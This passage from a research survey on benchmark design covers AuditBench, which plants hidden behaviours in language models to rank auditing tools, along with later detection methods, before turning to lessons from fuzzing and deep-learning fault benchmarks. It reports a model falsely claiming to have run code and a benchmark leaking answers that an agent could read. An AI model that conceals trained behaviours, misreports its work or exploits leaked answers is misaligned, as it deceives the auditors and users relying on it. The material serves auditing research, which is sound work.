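The ranking of the training methods changed from one behaviour to another, so we can't simply correct AuditBench's scores for the method used. Szablewski and colleagues also point out that AuditBench doesn't ensure that models trained to have the same behaviour show it equally strongly, so document-trained models may be easier to audit partly because their behaviour is more obvious. However, their study used models with about one billion parameters, compared with Llama's 70 billion, and didn't test the helper-model tools that did best on AuditBench.

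Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find if the training damages the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used a less damaging method to retrain 80 published models, each with a hidden rule for making a decision. The logit lens improved most at revealing the rule in the models that recovered the most general ability. They list AuditBench in their overview as reporting only how often the planted behaviour appears. The revised AuditBench paper does check for damage, and found that three retrained models kept 95.4% of the original model's performance at following instructions. But the check covered only three of the 56 models, and the AuditBench team also noticed invented facts and off-topic remarks.

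The best way to settle the question is to try the same tool on both planted and natural behaviours, as Kane and colleagues did. Their method trains a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, which a model that already has the behaviour should learn faster. The method distinguished seven Qwen-based AuditBench models from ordinary Qwen. Kane and colleagues had chosen those seven because they showed their planted behaviours clearly, so the result may not hold for models that show theirs more weakly.

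The method also worked on a natural behaviour, falsely claiming to have run code. Training 5% of the adjustable parameters on examples of this got the model to 64% of the score it reached when all the adjustable parameters were trained. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the earlier search hadn't found in the model, the figure was zero. These results are encouraging, but the auditor has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, and Kane and colleagues didn't compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

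### Later tools tested on AuditBench

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) reported the highest score so far with AuditBench's own investigator agent. An introspection adapter is a small addition to a model's weights that makes the model describe its own trained behaviour when asked. The team trained one adapter on several hundred other models with planted behaviours, then added it to the AuditBench models. The agent succeeded in 59% of runs with this tool, compared with 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

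The adapter's lead may be smaller now. The revised AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for text completion with a helper, and Shenoy's comparison appears to predate the retrained models. Three of the AuditBench researchers also worked on the adapter, so a replication by another group would be useful.

Shenoy and colleagues also ran a test closer to a real audit. They normally train the adapter on the original Llama model and then add it to a version with a newly planted behaviour. For two behaviours, they instead trained the adapter on a model that already had the behaviour. The share of answers that correctly described the behaviour fell from 22% to 8% for one and from 26% to 10% for the other. The adapter therefore still works when the behaviour was there before the adapter was trained, but much less well, and it would probably do worse than its 59% on a model whose faults nobody planted.

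Other researchers have used the models with different scoring rules. *WaXup* (2026), a newer self-report method, asks each of the 56 Qwen-based models 50 questions and counts the answers that reveal the behaviour. Its results can't be compared with the investigator's success rates, because it has no agent making ten guesses. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* evaluates two methods that compare a trained model with a reference model. The comparison is easy on AuditBench because the original Llama is public, but Szablewski and colleagues point out that many of the most advanced models have no natural reference. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reuses the training recipe to plant four of the behaviours in its own models.

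## How to design a benchmark for testing research

The eight cases from CleverHans to AuditBench rank different things and rely on different kinds of ground truth.

| Case | What it ranks | Test subjects | Ground truth | Score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | Whatever the user compares, usually defences | The user's own models and data | Labels, and whether an attack succeeds | Robust accuracy | No shared subjects |
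| RobustBench | Defended models | The models entered, on fixed images | Labels, and the best attack result so far | Robust accuracy | Defences can overfit to AutoAttack |
| AttackBench | Attack programs | Nine image classifiers | Smallest change that any tested program found | Optimality | Few models, and an unknown true minimum |
| AutoAdvExBench | AI agents | 75 defended classifiers | Whether the attack works | Share of defences broken | Unknown number of unbreakable defences |
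| Collections of real bugs | Tools that find, locate or repair bugs | Faulty programs, usually with fixes | A fix from the original source | Varies by study | Many bugs differ from the originals or won't run |
| DeepCrime | Test sets, or bug finders | Programs with inserted faults | The inserted fault | Mutation score, or faults found | Loose resemblance to real faults |
| Comparisons of generators and selectors | Test generators and selection methods | Ordinary models, many trained on MNIST | Labels, or the assumption that a label still holds | Mostly number of failures | Many failures may share one fault |
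| AuditBench | Auditing tools | 56 language models | The planted behaviour | Share of audits that identify it | Results depend on the planting method |

Each of the eight cases holds part of an experiment fixed and varies the rest. RobustBench runs the same attacks on different models, and AttackBench runs different attacks on the same models. The cases differ most in how they establish the right answer. AuditBench and DeepCrime insert faults deliberately, so at least one fault in each subject is known. For a real bug, the evidence is a fix. A successful attack proves that a model fails on an image, but an unsuccessful one proves very little. None of the eight supplies a complete list of a subject's faults, so a perfect score never shows that a tool found every fault.

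Researchers in other areas of computing faced these problems earlier. Sim, Easterbrook and Holt (2003), in *Using benchmarking to advance research*, observed that rapid technical progress often accompanies a widely used benchmark. Sim's slides on their theory, *Benchmarking*, divide a benchmark into a motivating comparison, a sample of tasks and performance measures. A test designed by one laboratory becomes a benchmark only when a research community accepts it. By that standard, RobustBench qualifies, but AIFaultBench is still too new.

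*Benchmarking as Empirical Standard in Software Engineering Research* (2021) noted that the field's official standards for empirical research still had no checklist for benchmarks. The most useful practical evidence comes from research on fuzzing ordinary software. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues examined 32 papers on new fuzzers and found problems in every evaluation. Their own experiments, which used more than 50,000 hours of processor time, showed that such problems can lead to wrong conclusions.

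### 1. Decide what to rank

Sim's examples of a motivating comparison all name a use. TREC assessed text search systems for experienced searchers, and TPC-A rated databases on cost effectiveness where records change constantly. Without a stated use, a ranking may be meaningless. In the comparison of 15 test selection methods, DSA found the most failures but gave the worst estimates of accuracy, so the best method depends on whether the developer wants to find failures or estimate accuracy.

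Builders also have to decide whether to rank a tool alone or together with the agent that uses it. AuditBench ranks each tool as used by one particular agent, and some tools that produced good evidence didn't help that agent. A ranking of the tools alone would be different. It would suit a human auditor better but be less useful to someone who wants to automate audits.

Sim warns against committing to a benchmark too early. A field is ready when it has several competing methods and researchers who already compare them. Before that, Sim suggests starting with shared example problems and adding scores later. Language model auditing may still be at this early stage, since the ranking of tools depends so much on how the behaviour got into the model.

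### 2. Choose the subjects

According to Sim, the task sample is the most controversial part of a benchmark's design. Klees and colleagues give an example of why. They compared the fuzzer AFLFast with AFL, which it was based on. AFLFast found more crashes in three programs from one software package, the same programs in which its inventors had found crashes. On two image and video programs that other researchers had used, the difference was not statistically significant. The median paper in their survey used seven real programs. They think that is too few and guess that 25 may be closer to the right number.

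AttackBench had a similar problem with only five CIFAR-10 models. One unusual network lowered the original FAB attack's average far below its usual score. Builders can reduce this problem by publishing the result for each subject, as AttackBench does, so readers can see which subjects decide the ranking.

Benchmark designers can also measure variety instead of just claiming it. Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) describe *Magma*, a fuzzing benchmark with 118 real bugs in seven widely used programs. They recorded which kinds of processor instruction each program executed and plotted the programs by similarity. The four programs in LAVA-M, an older benchmark, were close together because they all come from the same package. This method measures only the variety of the programs, and the researchers counted the bugs separately by type.

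Collections of machine learning bugs lack variety partly because of their sources. Jahangirova and colleagues found that about 75% of the bugs they audited came from programs that sort inputs into classes, and only 15% from programs that predict a number. They also point out that people usually put a model on GitHub once it works, so mistakes made during development don't appear there. Researchers in an earlier study interviewed developers and learned of many types of fault they had not found on GitHub or Stack Overflow. Jahangirova and colleagues suggest recording developers' intermediate versions as they work. This would take considerable resources, but it would also supply the complete code and data that forum posts often lack.

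Subjects must also be practical to use. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) started from 850 DeepCrime mutants and ended with a benchmark of 25 inserted faults in six models. Even then, the study had to leave some out because one experiment on them took more than 48 hours, and one of the tools couldn't handle three of the six models.

### 3. Obtain ground truth

Builders can collect real faults, insert faults themselves, or treat the best result so far as the answer.

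Jahangirova and colleagues advise benchmark builders to define exactly what they count as a real fault. Their four conditions can serve as a checklist, and a builder who relaxes one should explain why the fault is still useful. They would accept a Stack Overflow post only if it includes the whole program, names the training data and has an accepted answer with a precise fix. They also want more fault collections from people who aren't evaluating their own tools.

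The third option is necessary when nobody can work out the true answer. AttackBench compares each attack with the smallest changes that any of the attacks found. Similarly, Ahmed and colleagues tried every relevant method of cleaning a faulty dataset, trained a model on each result, and took the dataset that produced the best model as the fix. Such an answer is provisional, so builders should keep the raw results and recalculate the scores when someone finds a better answer.

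Researchers disagree about whether realism matters more than control. Klees and colleagues lean towards using real programs with known bugs, because they are more confident that results from these programs will carry over to practice. Inserted faults may also follow a pattern that tools can learn. LAVA-M contains more than 2,000 inserted bugs, all of one simple type. Klees and colleagues cite experiments in which fairly simple techniques found effectively all of them.

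However, controlling how faults are introduced can reveal things that a collection of natural faults can't. AuditBench planted each behaviour in several ways, which showed that text completion ranked first because of its results on models trained on documents. With only naturally occurring behaviours, AuditBench might have recommended that tool without identifying its limits.

Magma combines the two approaches. For each bug, Hazimeh and colleagues found the change that had fixed it and undid that change in the latest version of the program. They also added a canary, a line of code that records whether the conditions for the bug have occurred. The bug is real, but the builders know where it is and can detect it automatically. They did this by hand because the conditions often became clear only from the discussion in the bug report. Even so, two undergraduates with no background in software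 security added over 60 bugs in a semester.

AIFaultBench records the code version and any available fix for each bug, so somebody could try the same with machine learning projects. Silent bugs would be the hardest, because a canary can check a condition in the code but can't easily check whether a model has learned badly.

Where both real and inserted faults are available, it is best to use both and report the results separately. When researchers compared four fault localisation tools on documented faults, DeepFD came third on inserted faults (mutants) and first on real ones, a difference that a pooled average would have hidden.

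### 4. Define success

Counting symptoms instead of faults can produce very large errors. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 inputs that crashed the program cxxfilt. AFL had classed all of them as unique. They ran every input on 812 later versions of the program, and if an input stopped causing a crash, they linked it to the bug fixed in that version. Nine fixes accounted for nearly all the inputs. AFLFast had found significantly more crashing inputs than AFL, but the difference in the number of bugs was not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

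Comparisons of test generators have the same weakness, since thousands of misread images may share one cause. Researchers who build these comparisons can't copy the solution exactly, because retraining a network to remove a fault also changes its answers on unrelated images. They could instead insert a fault, train many copies of the network with and without it, and count only the failures that are clearly more common in the copies with the fault.

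Dividing success into stages also helps. Magma records whether a fuzzer has reached a bug, triggered it and detected it. Suppose a program divides by a number from the input file. The fuzzer reaches the bug when the program runs the line containing the division, triggers it when the number is zero, and detects it when it reports the fault. A tool that reaches many bugs but triggers few needs better inputs, while one that triggers many but detects few needs a better oracle. AuditBench does something similar by testing separately whether a tool's output contains evidence of the behaviour.

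A benchmark should also count false alarms. *torchtest2* (2026), which describes a tool for finding silent bugs in neural networks, includes a comparison that credits a tool only for alarms it doesn't also raise on the healthy version of the model, so a tool that always reports every fault would score zero. The healthy models should be real ones, because running the tool on 103 real models revealed false alarms that 600 randomly generated networks had not. AuditBench's main test lacks such models.

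Before releasing a benchmark, its builders should test it on entries whose correct scores they already know. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a checklist for benchmarks of AI agents. Its best example is τ-bench, which includes airline customers' requests that an agent should refuse. A program that always returned an empty reply succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, because the scoring counted an empty reply as a refusal. Among ten popular benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues found flawed scoring in seven and flawed tasks in seven.

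Scoring an entry that does nothing would also have exposed the problem with AttackBench, which gave a score well above zero to a program that never began its search. Zhu and colleagues also recommend an automatic solver that completes every task, to prove that the tasks are possible. For AutoAdvExBench, the solver would need a working attack on each of the 75 defences, and trying to build it would show how many an expert could break. If a language model does the scoring, as in AuditBench, Zhu and colleagues ask for evidence that its scores agree with people's.

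Some researchers want one overall score and others want several. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) distinguishes how many bugs a fuzzer finds in a fixed time from how quickly it finds them. The number of bugs matters more to a service that tests software for months, while speed matters more to a team about to release a new version. The paper also combines the results into a single score, which favours fuzzers that find many bugs quickly across many programs.

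Combining measures into a single score is risky. Klees and colleagues give the example of the area under a curve of crashes over time, where a fuzzer that steadily finds five crashes can score higher than one that finds ten at the last moment. AttackBench's score also depends on an area, and a single difficult image can shrink the gaps between attacks. A benchmark can still use a single score to order a table if it also reports the separate results for readers with other priorities.

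### 5. Fix budgets and settings

The time limit can change which fuzzer performs better. In tests on a program called nm with one set of starting files, AFLFast found a median of four crashes after six hours, and AFL found none. After 24 hours, the medians were 14 for AFL and 8 for AFLFast. Both differences were statistically significant. Klees and colleagues therefore recommend running fuzzers for at least 24 hours and plotting the results over time, so readers can choose the time limit that matters to them.

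The choice of starting file mattered just as much. With an empty file, AFLFast found a median of 1,239 crashes in nm and AFL found 448. With a small valid file, AFLFast found 24 and AFL found 23. Yet 19 of the 32 papers described their starting files only as non-empty or valid.

The 2025 comparison of test generators did not use a common perturbation budget, so its detection rates partly reflect how much each tool changed the images. A fairer comparison would run each generator at several budgets and plot the results against the budget, as AttackBench does for attacks.

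The limit should cover everything that takes time or money. AttackBench's limit covers every pass through the model, but AuditBench's leaves out the text that tools return. Builders could invite each tool's developers to choose settings that suit the limit, using practice subjects that don't count towards the score. This takes more time than running everything with default settings, but it better shows what each tool can do.

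### 6. Repeat the runs and include enough faults

Seventeen of the 32 fuzzing papers didn't report how many times each tool was run, and Klees and colleagues think most of these used only one run. On nm, one run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs, while one run of AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast, so comparing the two single runs would have favored the wrong tool.

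Even 30 runs may not be enough. On the program gif2png, the medians were 51 and 39, but the difference was not statistically significant. Klees and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one tool's results tend to be higher than the other's without assuming a bell-curve distribution. *SoK* (2024), a later review of fuzzing evaluations, repeats their advice on multiple runs and statistical tests. Training adds the same kind of uncertainty in machine learning, so DeepCrime's result for a mutant can change from one set of runs to the next.

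Repeated runs reduce the effect of a tool's randomness, but they can't make up for having too few faults. Suppose tool A finds 60% of the faults in a benchmark and tool B finds 70%. If we treat the results as independent samples of n faults, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√( (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / n ) = √( 0.45 / n ).

| Number of faults | Standard error | The 10-point gap in standard errors |
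|---|---|---|
| 49 | 9.6 points | 1.0 |
| 173 | 5.1 points | 2.0 |
| 652 | 2.6 points | 3.8 |

Researchers usually want the gap between two tools' scores to be about two standard errors before they rule out chance. A 10-point gap could easily be luck on the 49 bugs reproduced in the audit of five collections, but it would be convincing on the 652 bugs that Shah and colleagues reproduced for AIFaultBench. A benchmark of 173 faults would only just reach the threshold if the tools scored exactly 60% and 70%. It would need about 350 faults to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

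But both tools run on the same faults, so the samples aren't independent. Some faults are easy for any tool and others are hard, and the faults that both tools find or both miss don't help us choose between them. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the faults that exactly one tool finds. Here are two invented results with 100 faults, in which A finds 60 and B finds 70 each time:

| | Both find | Only A finds | Only B finds | Neither finds | p |
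|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B finds everything A does | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 0.002 |
| The tools find largely different faults | 42 | 18 | 28 | 12 | 0.18 |

If the tools were equally good, a fault found by only one of them would be equally likely to have been found by A or B. In the first row, B found all ten of these faults. A split that one-sided would have a probability of only 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. In the second row, a split of 18 to 28 could easily happen by chance. Both rows have the same percentages, so readers can't run a paired test from percentages alone. Builders should also publish which faults each tool found.

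Even with pairing, a very small benchmark can fail to show a significant difference. If B finds the same 29 of 49 faults as A and five more, p is still 0.06.

All these calculations also assume that the faults are independent. AIFaultBench's bugs come from 105 projects, and bugs from the same project may be similarly easy or hard for a given tool. AuditBench's 56 models share only 14 behaviours. One remedy is to calculate the margin of error by repeatedly drawing whole projects at random, instead of single bugs. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (Jahan, 2026) does this by drawing whole programs.

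### 7. Check reference code against the original

Benchmark builders often rewrite methods to fit a common interface, and a mistake in the new code can make a method look weaker than it is, as happened with DeepSec's version of FGSM. Comparing that version with the one in CleverHans would have revealed the error before publication.

To check a new version carefully against the original, the builder can run both on the same model, inputs and budget, then compare the results for each input. Matching averages aren't enough, because two programs can succeed equally often on different images. A test case with a known answer, such as FGSM on a linear model, is also useful. If the two versions differ only because of their default settings, as with APGD in ART, the builder should make the settings match or list the versions as separate entries.

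The subjects need checking as well. Running both versions of every program, as Wang and colleagues do for JunoBench, would have exposed most of the entries in Defects4ML that contain no real bug. Reproducing the crashes also improved JunoBench's labels. An earlier study had assigned causes to 74 of the crashes without running the notebooks, and the team found that seven of those causes were wrong after reproducing and fixing the crashes.

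### 8. Hold subjects back

A benchmark should test a tool on programs it hasn't seen, not just on new examples from programs in its training data. Jahan made 5,542 records of training runs by inserting faults into 38 programs from Stack Overflow, then trained a simple classifier to tell four types of fault apart. The classifier scored 0.469 when runs of the same program appeared in both the training and test data, but only 0.279 when they didn't. Guessing would score 0.25. Jahan attributes the gap to signals that identify the program rather than the fault. The size of the gap may differ elsewhere, since the study used inserted faults and only 38 programs, but the result is a strong reason to keep whole programs out of the training data.

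For AuditBench, this would mean holding back whole behaviours and perhaps a whole planting method.

The answers can also leak during a test. KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, left correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. Magma's canaries avoid a less obvious leak by recording the condition without branching. An ordinary "if" statement would create a new branch in the program, and a fuzzer that looks for new branches would then steer towards the bug.

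Researchers disagree about whether to publish a benchmark's subjects. Publishing them lets outsiders find mistakes. Carlini could rerun DeepSec's attacks because the code was public. Jahangirova and colleagues could compare bugs with their sources for the same reason, but had to leave out ShapeTracer's 60 industrial programs, which could not be released. However, publishing the subjects also makes overfitting more likely, as the MeanSparse entries on RobustBench suggest.

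Klees and colleagues propose combining a fixed public set of programs with a part that changes often, possibly through a regular competition. After each round, the organisers would add at least some of the hidden programs to the public set, so outsiders could check them then. For this to work, the organisers must be able to keep making good new programs and must run everyone's tools.

Authors can get part of the benefit on their own by freezing a tool before trying it on new subjects. *torchtest2* did this with new families of networks, and the tool's detection rates held up.

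### 9. Package the environment

Most of the candidate defences didn't make it into AutoAdvExBench because their code wouldn't run, and many bugs in the audit couldn't be reproduced because of version problems. Jahangirova and colleagues recommend Docker images or similar containers.

Archiving the finished image is safer than archiving the instructions for building it, because the instructions may download something that later disappears. JunoBench provides both, so users can also modify the environment. The archive should not depend on a project's own website, because its links may stop working, as gDefects4DL's have.

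A benchmark should include the faulty program, the fixed program, the data, and a link to the source for each bug. Jahangirova and colleagues had to exclude several other sets of faulty programs because one of these was missing. NeuraLint, for example, provided 34 faulty programs without the fixed versions. Licences can also prevent builders from sharing the data. Wang and colleagues replaced four restricted datasets with random values in the same format, which works for reproducing a crash but not for a bug that lowers accuracy.

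A container doesn't include the graphics processor, and a new testing tool may not install alongside a framework from 2018. The best solution is to keep the original environment as evidence of the bug and, where possible, add a version that runs on current software, after checking that the fault has the same effect there.

### 10. Version and maintain the benchmark

Even a good benchmark goes out of date. In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) report that 57 of the 138 bugs in the Magma benchmark no longer fitted the current versions of the programs. For version 1.3, released in 2025, they repaired most of these and retired 11, which left 127. Researchers had also published 246 new vulnerabilities in the same programs since the previous version of the benchmark.

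A bug that fits the new code may still be impossible to trigger. In 24-hour tests of version 1.3, three fuzzers reached 77 of the 127 bugs but triggered only 43. One input that triggers a bug proves that the bug is still active, so the team has added a way to collect such inputs for each bug.

Renewing a benchmark makes it more relevant and harder to overfit, but it breaks comparisons with older results. Hazimeh and colleagues describe how it can also make new comparisons unfair. Suppose one fuzzer finds ten bugs in a program, and the developers fix them. If a later study compares that fuzzer with another on the repaired version, the first will seem worse than it is because the bugs it found are gone. Putting known bugs back into the new version avoids this problem.

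The simplest compromise is to freeze and number each version of the benchmark, then rerun the leading tools whenever a new version comes out. The number should show when scores are no longer comparable, as CleverHans's numbering was meant to do. Results should also include the tool's version. Most records in the *torchtest2* evaluation include the exact version of the code that produced them.

Benchmark maintainers should publish corrections as carefully as new releases. A dated list of changes, kept with the data, would help readers notice revisions such as those to the audit's percentages and AuditBench's scores.

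All this takes years of work, and Sim lists the cost of maintenance as one of the dangers of benchmarking. Funders and universities tend to reward new papers more than repairs to old datasets. A team that can't promise long-term maintenance should at least archive a complete final version and let others take over.
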